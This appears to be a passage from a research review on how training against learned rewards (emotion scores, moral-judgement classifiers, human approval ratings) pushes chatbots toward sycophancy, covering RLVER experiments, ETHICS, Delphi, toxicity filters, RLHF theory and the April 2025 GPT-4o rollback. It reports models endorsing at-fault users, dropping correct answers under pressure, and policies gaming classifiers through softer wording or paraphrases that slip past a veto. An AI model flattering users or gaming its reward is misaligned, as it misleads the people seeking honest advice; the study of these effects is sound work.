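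Gemma-4's labels also show a lower bar, with *c* down by 0.69 and no clear change in d′. Zhang and colleagues had planned to show that d′ changed by less than 0.2 in either direction. In two of four comparisons, they could not rule out an increase of more than 0.2, but they ruled out a fall of that size in all four. The calculation assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which cannot be tested with only one pair of rates from each run.

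### Other possible causes

Models trained with more validation-seekers also moved further from the base model, which alone might have raised endorsement. Zhang and colleagues compared models at the same KL divergence from the base model and found that the share of validation-seekers still affected endorsement. Divergence unrelated to the share had almost no effect. In the runs without validation-seekers, no saved version of the Qwen policy changed its endorsement rate by more than 3 points, however far it had moved.

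They also replaced the emotion score with a rating of the whole conversation from 1 to 10. The rating model saw neither the user's profile nor the emotion score, and its instructions did not mention agreement. Endorsement of at-fault posters who asked for honesty still rose by 13.1 points when the share of validation-seekers increased from 0 to 50 per cent, compared with 17.4 points under the emotion score. So the effect does not require RLVER's particular reward. But the rating model saw the users' replies, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with the emotion scores, so the users' hidden wishes could still influence the reward.

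The effect also appeared with four new wordings of the honesty request. With a third judge, GLM-4-9B, which labelled replies more leniently, the increase was only 1.1 points for every 10-point rise in the share of validation-seekers. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size.

Conversations during training suggest why the policy also became readier to endorse users who did not want validation. Endorsement of characters who wanted reflection or analysis rose from 71 to 92 per cent. The opening message was only weakly informative about what the user wanted, identifying the goal with a balanced accuracy of 63 per cent. The policy also seldom tried challenging anyone. The training method compares four conversations with the same user and strengthens whatever scored above average. If all four reassure the user, the comparison cannot show that candour would have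 scored higher. The policy may therefore have endorsed these users more often than even the strategy with the best average score would.

### Telling the policy what the user wants

The result changed when Zhang and colleagues kept RLVER's usual mix but stated each user's goal during training, either in the policy's instructions or in the user's first message. The trained policies endorsed at least 96 per cent of posters whose stated goal was validation, whether or not the posters were at fault. When the stated goal was something else, the policies endorsed at-fault posters less often than the base model did, by 5 to 33 percentage points depending on the run and the judge.

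This protects people who want candour at the expense of those who want comfort, whom the policy now clears of fault almost automatically. Endorsement was no more closely tied to fault than in the base model. The reward now reflected each user's stated goal instead of an average, but it still depended on how much the user liked the answer, and knowing the user's goal did not make that reaction a better guide to fault. Some of the hidden-goal effect also remained, since at-fault posters who asked for honesty were still endorsed about 3 points more than in the base model. Most real users don't state such goals, and Zhang and colleagues present these runs as a way to diagnose the problem, not to fix it.

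### What standard benchmarks missed

A developer using common tests of sycophancy and empathy would have had little warning. On SycophancyEval, which tests whether a model changes its answers to suit the user, the trained Qwen models stayed within about 4 points of the base model. On EQ-Bench 3, a test of emotional intelligence, the base model scored 50.3 and the 15 trained models that Zhang and colleagues tested scored between 48 and 58. The trained models' scores were unrelated to the share of validation-seekers.

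Cheng and colleagues' measure of emotional validation did not rise either. They define emotional validation as reassurance and empathy without critique, but when Qwen-family models wrote warm replies that named a fault, the automatic measure still counted 73 to 92 per cent of them as validation. It therefore measured warmth more than agreement. Their framework separately measures moral endorsement, the share of at-fault posters whom a model clears. This is close to what Zhang and colleagues counted and should detect the shift, so developers already have a suitable test if they report it separately.

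### Released models and the limits of the evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tested empathy-trained models that other groups had released, comparing each with its base model. When at-fault posters asked for honesty, five of the six usable models endorsed them more often than their base models did, according to both judges. Kardia-R1 had the largest increase, from 30 to 64 per cent according to Qwen3.6.

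Before running this test, they had predicted that two of the models would show the effect. One of the RLVER models did, with increases of 3.1 and 5.6 points from the two judges. The other, MINT-4B, did not show a clear effect, with a change of −0.4 points when Qwen3.6 was the judge and a barely significant increase of 2.6 when Gemma-4 was. MINT-4B's developers had trained it on a different kind of empathy reward. The released models differ from their base models in data, reward and training method, so even the five positive results cannot show that the mix of users was responsible.

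The controlled experiments are much stronger evidence about cause, but they cover a narrow setting. One family of models simulated all the users, and nearly all the runs trained the same small policy. The effect depends on how strongly the simulator rewarded validation, and real people who want validation may react differently. The training conversations were also in Chinese and lasted several turns, while the tests used single replies to English posts. Llama-3.1-8B was the only other policy trained. After training with 50 per cent validation-seekers, it endorsed at-fault posters who asked for honesty 18 to 22 percentage points more often. But that rate also rose by 6 points in one Llama run without any validation-seekers, so the mix may not explain all of the effect in that model.

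No remedy worked reliably. The effects of penalising endorsement varied between runs, and one version of the penalty made training collapse. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding users who reward being challenged, but did not test this. Removing validation-seekers from training did keep the Qwen policy close to its base model. Developers can do this if they invent their users, but those who train on real customers' reactions have much less control over what the customers want.

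## What happens when the score predicts moral judgement?

Zhang and colleagues used a Reddit forum's verdicts to check what an emotion-trained policy told people. If developers instead use predictions of such verdicts as the score, a chatbot can no longer raise that score just by making the user feel better.

### Turning verdicts into a score

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict ordinary moral judgements. It covers justice, duties, virtues, wellbeing and commonsense morality. In the commonsense part, a model reads a first-person account and predicts whether people would say the narrator clearly should not have acted that way.

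Workers on Mechanical Turk wrote about 10,000 short accounts in pairs, with one narrator doing something clearly wrong and the other not. Five other workers labelled each account, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed. About 11,000 longer accounts came from r/AmITheAsshole, the forum that Zhang and colleagues used. The researchers kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95 per cent agreement.

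In the wellbeing part, workers ranked scenarios by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. A model then learned from these rankings to score each scenario, as a reward model does.

Filtering for consensus produces labels that few people would dispute, but also removes the hard cases. The man who shouted at his brother over a debt may well be asking about one of those. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 posts that split the forum's voters and tested whether a model's confidence could distinguish them from clear-cut posts. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the three models scored 56, 58 and 69. A developer using one of these models as a reward would get little warning that it was scoring a question people disagree on.

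### Accuracy on easy and hard examples

The best model, ALBERT-xxlarge, averaged 71.0 per cent on the ordinary ETHICS test and 47.9 per cent on a harder one. Guessing would average 24.2 per cent, because several tasks give credit only if the model gets every example in a related group right. On commonsense morality, guessing gives 50 per cent. RoBERTa-large did best on the ordinary test of that task, with 90.4 per cent, but fell to 63.4 per cent on the harder one.

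To build the harder test, the researchers trained two small language models on four-fifths of the examples and tested them on the rest. They repeated this with five different splits and kept the examples on which the small models did worst. Choosing examples this way is bound to lower the scores of similar models, so 63.4 per cent is not an estimate of accuracy on everyday cases. The result still matters to anyone planning to optimise against the classifier, because optimisation also favours inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

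Small changes in wording caused some of the errors. One narrator urges a woman to be sterilised "to improve the gene pool". A small commonsense model gave a 37 per cent probability that he was clearly in the wrong if he "advised" her, and 63 per cent if he "commanded" her. Commanding is arguably worse, though most people would condemn both. The woman's name should make no difference, but changing it from Lauren to Ruth lowered the probability from 55 to 46 per cent. The wellbeing model scored winning $100,000 above winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth above a severe car accident.

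### Delphi

A year later, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) described Delphi, a much larger predictor of moral judgement. Delphi takes a short description of a situation and returns a verdict such as "it's rude". The public could try it online and sent it more than four million queries. A journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), followed.

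Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million judgements, mostly by educated white Americans. About 1.5 million came from Social Chemistry, a dataset of everyday situations, and 21,000 came from ETHICS. The underlying language model had 11 billion parameters and had already been trained on commonsense questions, since judging whether a child may touch a socket with a coin requires knowing what electricity does.

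Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8 per cent of the examples held out from its training, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4. Delphi had an advantage because it had trained on other judgements from the same collection. It reached 86.9 per cent after training on a thousandth of the examples, so most of the test cases were probably easy for a model that already knew a good deal about everyday life.

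Jiang and colleagues wanted verdicts to change when the wording changed something that matters, and often they did:

| Situation | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|
| Killing a bear | Wrong |
| Killing a bear to save a child | Okay |
| Killing a bear to please a child | Wrong |
| Ignoring a phone call from my friend | Rude |
| Ignoring a phone call from my friend with whom I just had a fight | Reasonable |

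Delphi was also tested on 259 situations with added context of varying complexity. The context always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, but the size of the shift matched in only 74.5 per cent of cases.

Other changes in verdict are harder to defend. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi rated spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children "reasonable", spending $15,000 or even $15 million "okay", and only spending $15 billion "wasteful". Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us* reports that Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" and becoming a cyborg "acceptable".

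Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi for prejudice by combining 213 social groups with 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, and 6.07 per cent of those about groups defined by their economic position, such as poor or homeless people. When the statements said that people *should* have the right, the overall figure fell to 0.2 per cent. This wording changes the meaning slightly, since poor people in many places lack rights that they ought to have. A developer using Delphi as a reward would need to know whether its scores reflected the rights people have or the rights they should have.

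### Is a predicted verdict a moral claim?

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that the task is misconceived, however accurate the model becomes. Some of their objections concern the data. Delphi outputs "it's bad" for drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but hardly immoral, and the short descriptions leave out context that could change a person's verdict.

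Their main objection is that Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as describing people's moral views when its output also prescribes. A survey reports what proportion of a population disapproves of something, whereas Delphi labels a situation that nobody in its data judged as wrong, which amounts to telling the reader how to act. An earlier version of the critique, *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), made the narrower point that even a good model of this kind can only mimic the judgements of the population that supplied its labels.

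Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgements. When people at a contest guessed the weight of an ox, the mean guess was very close to the true weight. Talat and colleagues call it a category error to treat morality the same way, because there is no measurement to check the answer against. In parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views of the Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could learn to approve of discrimination. Debate can change such views over time, but nobody can argue with a trained model or hold it to account. The crowdworkers could answer for their own judgements, but they don't know how the model uses them.

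In the journal version, Jiang and colleagues say that Delphi predicts participants' judgements and does not prescribe a moral truth. They also say they don't necessarily endorse the judgements it learned from. They give two reasons for learning from examples: AI systems have trouble applying abstract rules that conflict, as when a lie would spare a loved one's feelings, and researchers who write the rules have to rely heavily on their own values. The method follows the philosopher John Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases.

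Jiang and colleagues also accept much of the criticism about prejudice. Rawls later argued that principles of justice should correct common judgements as well as fit them, and they agree that a system like Delphi needs both principles and common judgements. They retrained Delphi with extra judgements on questions it had got wrong, many of them about social justice. This reduced its disagreement with the human rights statements from 1.3 to 0.7 per cent. Another version combines Delphi's predictions with ten explicit moral rules.

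This is a fair defence of Delphi as a way to study moral judgement, but it doesn't cover using the score as a reward. Talat and colleagues are right that the prediction becomes a prescription in that use, because training would make Delphi's verdicts the standard for a policy's replies, whatever Delphi's designers intended.

### Using a moral score as a veto

A developer can use a moral score to rule out some actions while the system pursues a different goal. *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tested this in 25 text adventure games from the 1980s, in which a player types commands such as "open door" and earns points for progress. Points are a poor guide to conduct in these games, since 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral when experts followed an efficient route to the end.

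To measure how the agents behaved, a team of students spent six months reading over 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every morally relevant event. They rated the severity of harmful acts from 1 to 3, with murder at 3, theft at 2 and attempted theft at 1. An agent's immorality score is the total severity of the harm it does to others in one play-through.

The agent has three parts. A language model suggests possible commands. A second network estimates the value of each command, written *Q*, which reflects the points it is likely to bring now and later. A classifier trained on the commonsense part of ETHICS then reads the command as a sentence, so that "steal lamp" becomes "I steal lamp.", and scores how wrong it is. The agent uses an adjusted value:

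Q′(c, a) = Q(c, a) − γ × 1[f(a) > τ]

Here *c* is the situation in the game, *a* the command and *f*(*a*) the classifier's score. The bracket equals 1 if that score exceeds the threshold τ and 0 otherwise. Hendrycks and colleagues set γ to 10, which is large enough to effectively ban flagged commands. If stealing the lamp has a value of 4 and opening the door a value of 3, an agent without the classifier would prefer to steal. If the classifier flags the theft, the value of stealing drops to −6 and the agent prefers the door.

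They compared this veto with other ways of using the classifier, and with the same methods using the students' annotations in its place:

| Method | Immorality | Share of game completed |
|---|---|---|
| No moral score | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier as a veto | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Classifier as a graded penalty on *Q* | 2.42 | 3.08% |
| Classifier as a penalty in the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Annotations as a veto | 0.13 | 3.52% |
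| Annotations as a penalty in the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |

The classifier's veto reduced immorality by 39 per cent with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text gives 64 per cent, but its results table does not support that figure.) Immorality fell in 22 of the 25 games, and two games account for about half of the reduction. The agents completed less than 4 per cent of each game on average, so they met few situations in which a player has to do harm to progress.

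Still, this is better evidence than a rise in the classifier's own score, because the classifier was not trained on the students' annotations. A yes-or-no ban also worked better than a graded penalty. The classifier's exact probabilities were very noisy, and the graded penalty let that noise influence every choice.

A veto limits how much an agent can gain by exploiting the classifier, because once a command's wrongness score is below the threshold, lowering it further brings no benefit. But the agent still picks the most valuable command the classifier allows, and where wrongdoing earns points, that may be a harmful act the classifier missed. The results with the annotations, which miss very little, suggest how much harm the classifier let through. An agent that could phrase its own commands would have more ways round the veto. It might find that the classifier blocks "steal lamp" but permits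 "pick up lamp", which has the same result in the game.

### Using a moral score as a target

Maximising a moral score relies on it much more heavily, because every increase in the score counts. Jiang and colleagues tried a mild version by using Delphi to help write stories. A language model proposed sentences, and the one Delphi scored as most morally positive was kept. Human raters scored the finished stories 12.1 to 30.5 per cent higher for prosocial content than stories from the strongest alternative methods, with no loss in language quality.

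As with the sketches of cats and crabs, optimising a prediction made people's actual judgements more favourable. But Delphi could choose only among sentences that an unchanged model had proposed. Neither the stories nor the text games involved training a language model over many rounds to write whatever gets the best predicted verdict.

The wording errors in ETHICS suggest how such training could go wrong. If "advised" gets a lower wrongness score than "commanded", a policy rewarded for low wrongness will tend to learn to use the softer verb. It can do this without understanding the classifier, which adversarial Goodhart would require. If the man asked a chatbot trained this way to help him describe the quarrel with his brother, it might change "I shouted at him" to "I raised my concerns". Like the added apologies in the causal Goodhart example, this would improve the predicted verdict without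 improving his conduct.

### When the target is a classifier of offensive language

The closest measured case is the effort to stop language models from producing toxic text, meaning abuse, threats and slurs. Developers train a classifier to predict whether readers would find a passage offensive, then use it to reduce such text. Offensiveness is narrower than moral wrongness, but the classifier is a learned proxy for a similar kind of disapproval.

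*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), by Johannes Welbl and colleagues, compared automatic toxicity scores with human ratings. Simple methods effectively lowered the automatic score. But after strong intervention, people often disagreed with the classifier about text it still scored as highly toxic.

Some disagreement of this kind is to be expected even if the classifier never changes. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of offensive replies and 5 per cent of harmless ones. If 100 replies in 1,000 are offensive, it correctly flags 90 and wrongly flags 45, so two-thirds of its flags are right. If training reduces the offensive replies to 5 in 1,000, the classifier correctly flags 4 or 5 and wrongly flags about 50, so only about 8 per cent of its flags are right. Further training to reduce flags would mostly suppress harmless text.

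The classifier's mistakes determine which harmless text disappears. If many of the training comments that mention gay people or Muslims are abusive, the classifier may learn to treat the words "gay" and "Muslim" as signs of abuse. A model optimised against it would then avoid those words even in friendly or factual sentences.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) tests for this using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. Detoxification greatly increased perplexity on toxic tweets in white-aligned English, as intended. Perplexity also rose, but less, on harmless tweets in the same variety of English, probably in part because the methods were trained on online comments rather than tweets. The researchers then tested harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities or had features of African-American English, and concluded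 that detoxification makes models less useful for the language of marginalised groups. Welbl and colleagues likewise found that it reduced models' coverage of text about these groups and in their dialects.

This loss affects particular groups of people, and a measure of offensiveness cannot detect it because it scores only what the model writes, not what the model has stopped writing.

### When models give moral advice themselves

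Developers can also use a general language model instead of a specialised classifier to give moral verdicts, much as RLVER uses one to give emotion scores. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, by Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), shows how far such verdicts can differ from people's. Its first study compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas.

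Cheung and colleagues found that the models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In other moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing over acting. A second study, with 490 participants, found the same bias and another that people did not share. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so its decision could depend on how the question was phrased. A model with this bias may say no both to "Should I tell my brother about the debt?" and to "Should I keep the debt from my brother?" According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the models also showed both biases in a third study based on everyday dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole, but the human participants did not.

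Cheung and colleagues studied the advice that models give and did not train any model on the answers. But a reward based on such answers would carry the same biases, and a policy could learn to exploit them.

They also help to show the difference between predicting a judgement and being right. The models' greater altruism is a prediction error if the aim is to match the average American, but it might be morally better. Their omission bias may be worse than people's, though philosophers disagree about how much the distinction between acting and failing to act should matter. The contradictory answers about the debt are a mistake on almost any moral view, because the only two options are telling the brother and keeping it from him. Developers can therefore detect some moral errors without knowing the right answer, by checking whether verdicts change when nothing relevant has changed, though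 a model that passes this check may still be consistently wrong.

### Should average judgement be the target?

Part of the case for average judgement is that somebody has to decide which replies a chatbot should favour. If developers write the principles themselves, a small group decides for millions of users. A large sample of ordinary people at least spreads that power more widely. Jiang and colleagues cite research finding that people's intuitions about philosophical cases are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. When Hendrycks and colleagues asked workers in India to judge the short commonsense accounts in ETHICS, the majority verdict matched the original label 93.9 per cent of the time. But the researchers had avoided divisive topics, so this is evidence of agreement only about clear cases.

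Averaging cancels out some of the readers' individual mistakes, which is why it works for guesses at an ox's weight. It does not remove a prejudice that most of them share. This objection holds even if there are moral facts, though Talat and colleagues would dispute that there are. A model trained on typical verdicts from a society that accepted slavery would have predicted those verdicts well and been badly wrong about slavery. Today's majority probably makes such mistakes too, and a fixed model would continue to reward them after people had changed their minds.

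Talat and colleagues would prefer to build safety into technology without asking it to make moral judgements, as with seat belts. That is sensible for many uses, but harder to apply to a chatbot that people ask for advice. When the man asks whether he was wrong to shout at his brother, a reply that only lists considerations still includes some and leaves out others, and a refusal may leave him to assume he did nothing wrong.

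Average judgement is most trustworthy where nearly everyone agrees. In those cases, developers can use it to rule out replies, as the veto did in the text games. In a contested quarrel, it is better to treat it as information about what other people think. A chatbot could tell the man that most readers would probably think he should apologise, and give their likely reasons. He could then disagree with them, or point out something they didn't know.

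## Why does training on approval make models agree with people?

A reward model trained on overall approval gives high scores to the kinds of responses its raters tended to prefer, which can include telling users they are right when they are mistaken.

### What raters preferred

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. The chatbots praised an argument more if the user claimed to like it. They often abandoned correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

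To find out whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices that Anthropic had used in training. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model used those features to predict the rater's choice. The model was right 71.3 per cent of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors that a reply would be chosen. More truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

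Raters rewarded both truth and agreement. To test which mattered more when the two conflicted, Sharma and colleagues wrote messages stating 266 common misconceptions and scored replies with the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. Sycophantic replies scored higher than corrections without an explanation 95 per cent of the time. They usually scored lower than corrections that explained the error, but for the hardest misconceptions they still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Crowdworkers also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The crowdworkers could not look anything up, and each sycophantic reply was the one that another reward model had scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The test therefore shows how raters respond to unusually persuasive sycophantic replies, which a heavily optimised policy might write.

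When a model was trained with reinforcement learning against the Claude 2 reward model, its comments on users' work became more biased towards what the user liked, and it more often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies from an earlier model (best-of-N sampling) reduced how often the mistake was repeated. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began.

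### When optimisation increases agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out what determines whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more or less sycophantic. They consider messages in which the user states or implies a false belief. They let *A* be 1 if a reply endorses the belief and 0 if it doesn't, and define a policy's sycophancy as its average value of *A* on such messages.

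Under the exponential reweighting formula, the new average of *A* equals the base model's average of *A* × e^(βr), divided by *Z*, the base model's average of e^(βr). Subtracting the old average of *A* gives:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Here *r* is the reward, β is the optimisation pressure and Cov is the covariance across the base model's replies, which is positive when agreeing replies tend to have higher values of e^(βr). *Z* is always positive, so optimisation increases agreement exactly when this covariance is positive. Because *A* is either 0 or 1, the formula can also be written as:

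change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where *p* is the share of base replies that agree, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among agreeing and correcting replies.

Suppose the man who quarrelled with his brother writes that he needn't repay the loan because they never put it in writing, and that he is wrong about this. The base model agrees with him 40 per cent of the time. The reward model gives 1.0 to every reply that agrees and 0.8 to every reply that corrects him, and β is 5. Measuring both rewards from 0.8 gives:

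- agreeing: m₁ = e^(5 × 0.2) = 2.718
- correcting: m₀ = e^0 = 1
- Z = 0.4 × 2.718 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.687
- change = 0.4 × 0.6 × (2.718 − 1) / 1.687 = 0.244

Agreement rises from 40 to about 64 per cent.

When β is small, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the change is roughly β × p(1 − p) × the difference in mean reward. Its direction then depends only on whether agreeing or correcting replies have the higher mean reward. In the example, this approximation gives 0.24, very close to the exact answer. At β = 20 it gives 0.96, which is impossible when agreement starts at 40 per cent.

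Under stronger optimisation pressure, the highest-scoring replies matter more than the mean, which can shift a model from correcting people to agreeing with them. In the last column of this table, correcting replies still score 0.8, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0.7 and the tenth scores 1.3. Agreeing replies therefore average 0.76, less than correcting ones, even though the highest-scoring reply is one that agrees.

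| β | Agreement if every agreeing reply scores 1.0 | Agreement if one in ten scores 1.3 and the rest 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 1 | 44.9% | 39.5% |
| 5 | 64.4% | 54.0% |
| 10 | 83.1% | 91.0% |

A developer who compared mean rewards, or tried a little optimisation first, would conclude that the second reward model was safe. The opposite reversal can also happen, with a few very highly rated corrections eventually reducing agreement.

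The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the base model agrees half the time. If only 1 per cent of base replies had agreed with the man, the reward gap in the first case would have raised agreement to 2.7 per cent at β = 5. Optimisation therefore has little agreement to amplify when the base model almost always corrects the error.

Best-of-N behaves similarly, except that it depends only on how the reward model ranks replies, so a reward difference of 0.001 has the same effect as one of 0.2. If every agreeing reply scores above every correcting one, best-of-2 returns a correction only when both draws are corrections, so agreement rises to 1 − 0.6² = 64 per cent. Best-of-8 raises it to 98 per cent.

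### How a slight preference becomes a large shift

Optimisation amplifies a gap in the reward, but the gap comes from the raters, and only from their comparisons of an agreeing reply with a correcting one. If a Bradley-Terry reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, the gap in mean reward equals the average log-odds that the agreeing reply wins such a comparison. The gap of 0.2 in the example corresponds to raters choosing the agreeing reply 55 per cent of the time, which is enough to raise agreement from 40 to 64 per cent at β = 5.

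Agreement can win most comparisons and still have a lower mean reward than correction. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it loses 99 per cent of the time. Agreement then wins 54 per cent of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so its mean reward is lower.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for a preference for agreement in three collections of human choices between replies. They used a language model to grade how strongly each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5 per cent of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, with ties in the rest. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the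 public compares chatbots, the figures were 28.4 and 19.8 per cent. In Community Alignment, which has raters in five countries, they were 15.8 and 14.3 per cent.

Raters' preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had stated a fact correctly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues rightly conclude that this weakens the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter. The preference was also modest, with the more agreeable reply winning 59 per cent of the time, excluding ties, in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. That is less reassuring, because optimisation can make a preference of that size much larger. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest that a reward model may fail to learn when agreement was deserved, but they did not train one on the data to test this.

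### How often does the reward favour agreement?

Shapira and colleagues compared how three publicly available reward models score agreement and correction. They took factual questions from Sharma's tests and added a user's wrong guess or a challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, they told a language model to write 64 replies supporting the user and 64 correcting him. The supportive replies had the higher mean reward on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, the largest of which had about 7 billion parameters.

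The reward models therefore scored correction higher on most prompts, and even the 30 to 40 per cent where they scored agreement higher may partly reflect style. Instructions to support someone tend to produce encouraging prose, which a reward model might score higher regardless of what the reply claims. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or tone. Agreement also matters less in some prompts than in others, such as one in which the user asks the chatbot for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

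They then tested whether the gap predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, drew replies from a different language model without telling it whom to support, and used best-of-N to select the highest-scoring reply. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction, as the theorem predicts. This could help explain the mixed effects that Sharma and colleagues found. The test is not very demanding, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the replies, but it does show that a gap measured on artificially supportive and corrective replies carries over to replies a model writes normally.

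Researchers compared a model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards. They compared only one pair of models, so the result is little evidence of how large the effect usually is.

### Rating answers to your own questions

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake and think the agreeing reply is correct. Someone who asks a question based on a false belief will probably still hold that belief when comparing the answers, but an independent rater may not share it. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that training on users' ratings of their own conversations produces more sycophancy than training on independent raters' choices.

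They did not test this, and the three collections of choices provide only weak evidence. When users made false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the more agreeable reply's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on their own conversations. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers choose as if they had written the request, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. This fits the conjecture, but across all claims the margin was slightly larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena. The collections also differ in their questions, raters and instructions. A proper test would give the same pairs of replies to the people who wrote the messages and to strangers.

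If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up ratings from a chatbot's own users are a particularly risky source of reward. They are also cheap, and developers of popular chatbots can collect them in enormous numbers.

### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that prevents optimisation from increasing sycophancy. They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the one that ordinary training would produce, subject to the condition that it agrees with a false belief no more often than the base model does. The solution is to train as usual but subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any reply that endorses the false belief:

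λ = max(0, ln(m₁ / m₀) / β)

In the loan example, *m*₁ / *m*₀ is e^1, so the penalty is 1/5 = 0.2. Agreeing replies then score 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, the same as corrections, and agreement returns to 40 per cent. In the second case in the table, where a few agreeing replies score very highly, the penalty is zero at β = 1 and about 0.27 at β = 10. A penalty set under weak optimisation would therefore be too small under stronger optimisation. Calculating the penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a single penalty that keeps average agreement at the base model's level.

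The correction is minimal in a precise sense, but that also limits what it achieves. Agreement stays at the base model's 40 per cent, so many replies would still give bad advice about the debt. The penalty also does not change the odds of one agreeing reply relative to another. In the second case at β = 10, about 98 per cent of the agreeing replies would be of the kind that the reward model scored highest, at 1.3, compared with 10 per cent in the base model.

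Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with this penalty. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N sampling by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. To use the penalty in training, developers would need to detect which messages contain a false belief and which replies endorse it. People often convey a belief indirectly, and a reply can endorse it by what it leaves out. The detector would be another learned proxy, and a policy optimised against it might learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

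### AI judges can reward agreement too

Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports replacing human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by other models. But an AI judge's instructions can still favour agreement, even though the judge has no pride to protect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking guides for desirable qualities such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

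The researchers picked 20 qualities because they seemed likely to make models agree inappropriately. For each quality, they used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, one with a guide that emphasised the quality and the other with a guide that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained towards the qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9 per cent of test conversations, compared with 36.9 per cent for those trained towards the opposites and 37.9 per cent for a model trained with a neutral judge. The average difference between the paired models grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000, when the model trained towards the quality agreed inappropriately more often in every pair. The difference was largest for supportiveness, at 6.0 points.

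These effects are small, and 20 qualities picked at random produced differences in both directions. But the difference widened, as one would expect if optimisation amplified a slight bias in the reward. This matters for emotional support chatbots, because their developers have good reason to ask a judge to look for these qualities.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI encountered the problem in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users soon complained that the chatbot praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which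 took about a day.

The company's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April. It attributed the behaviour to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explained that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and more recent data.

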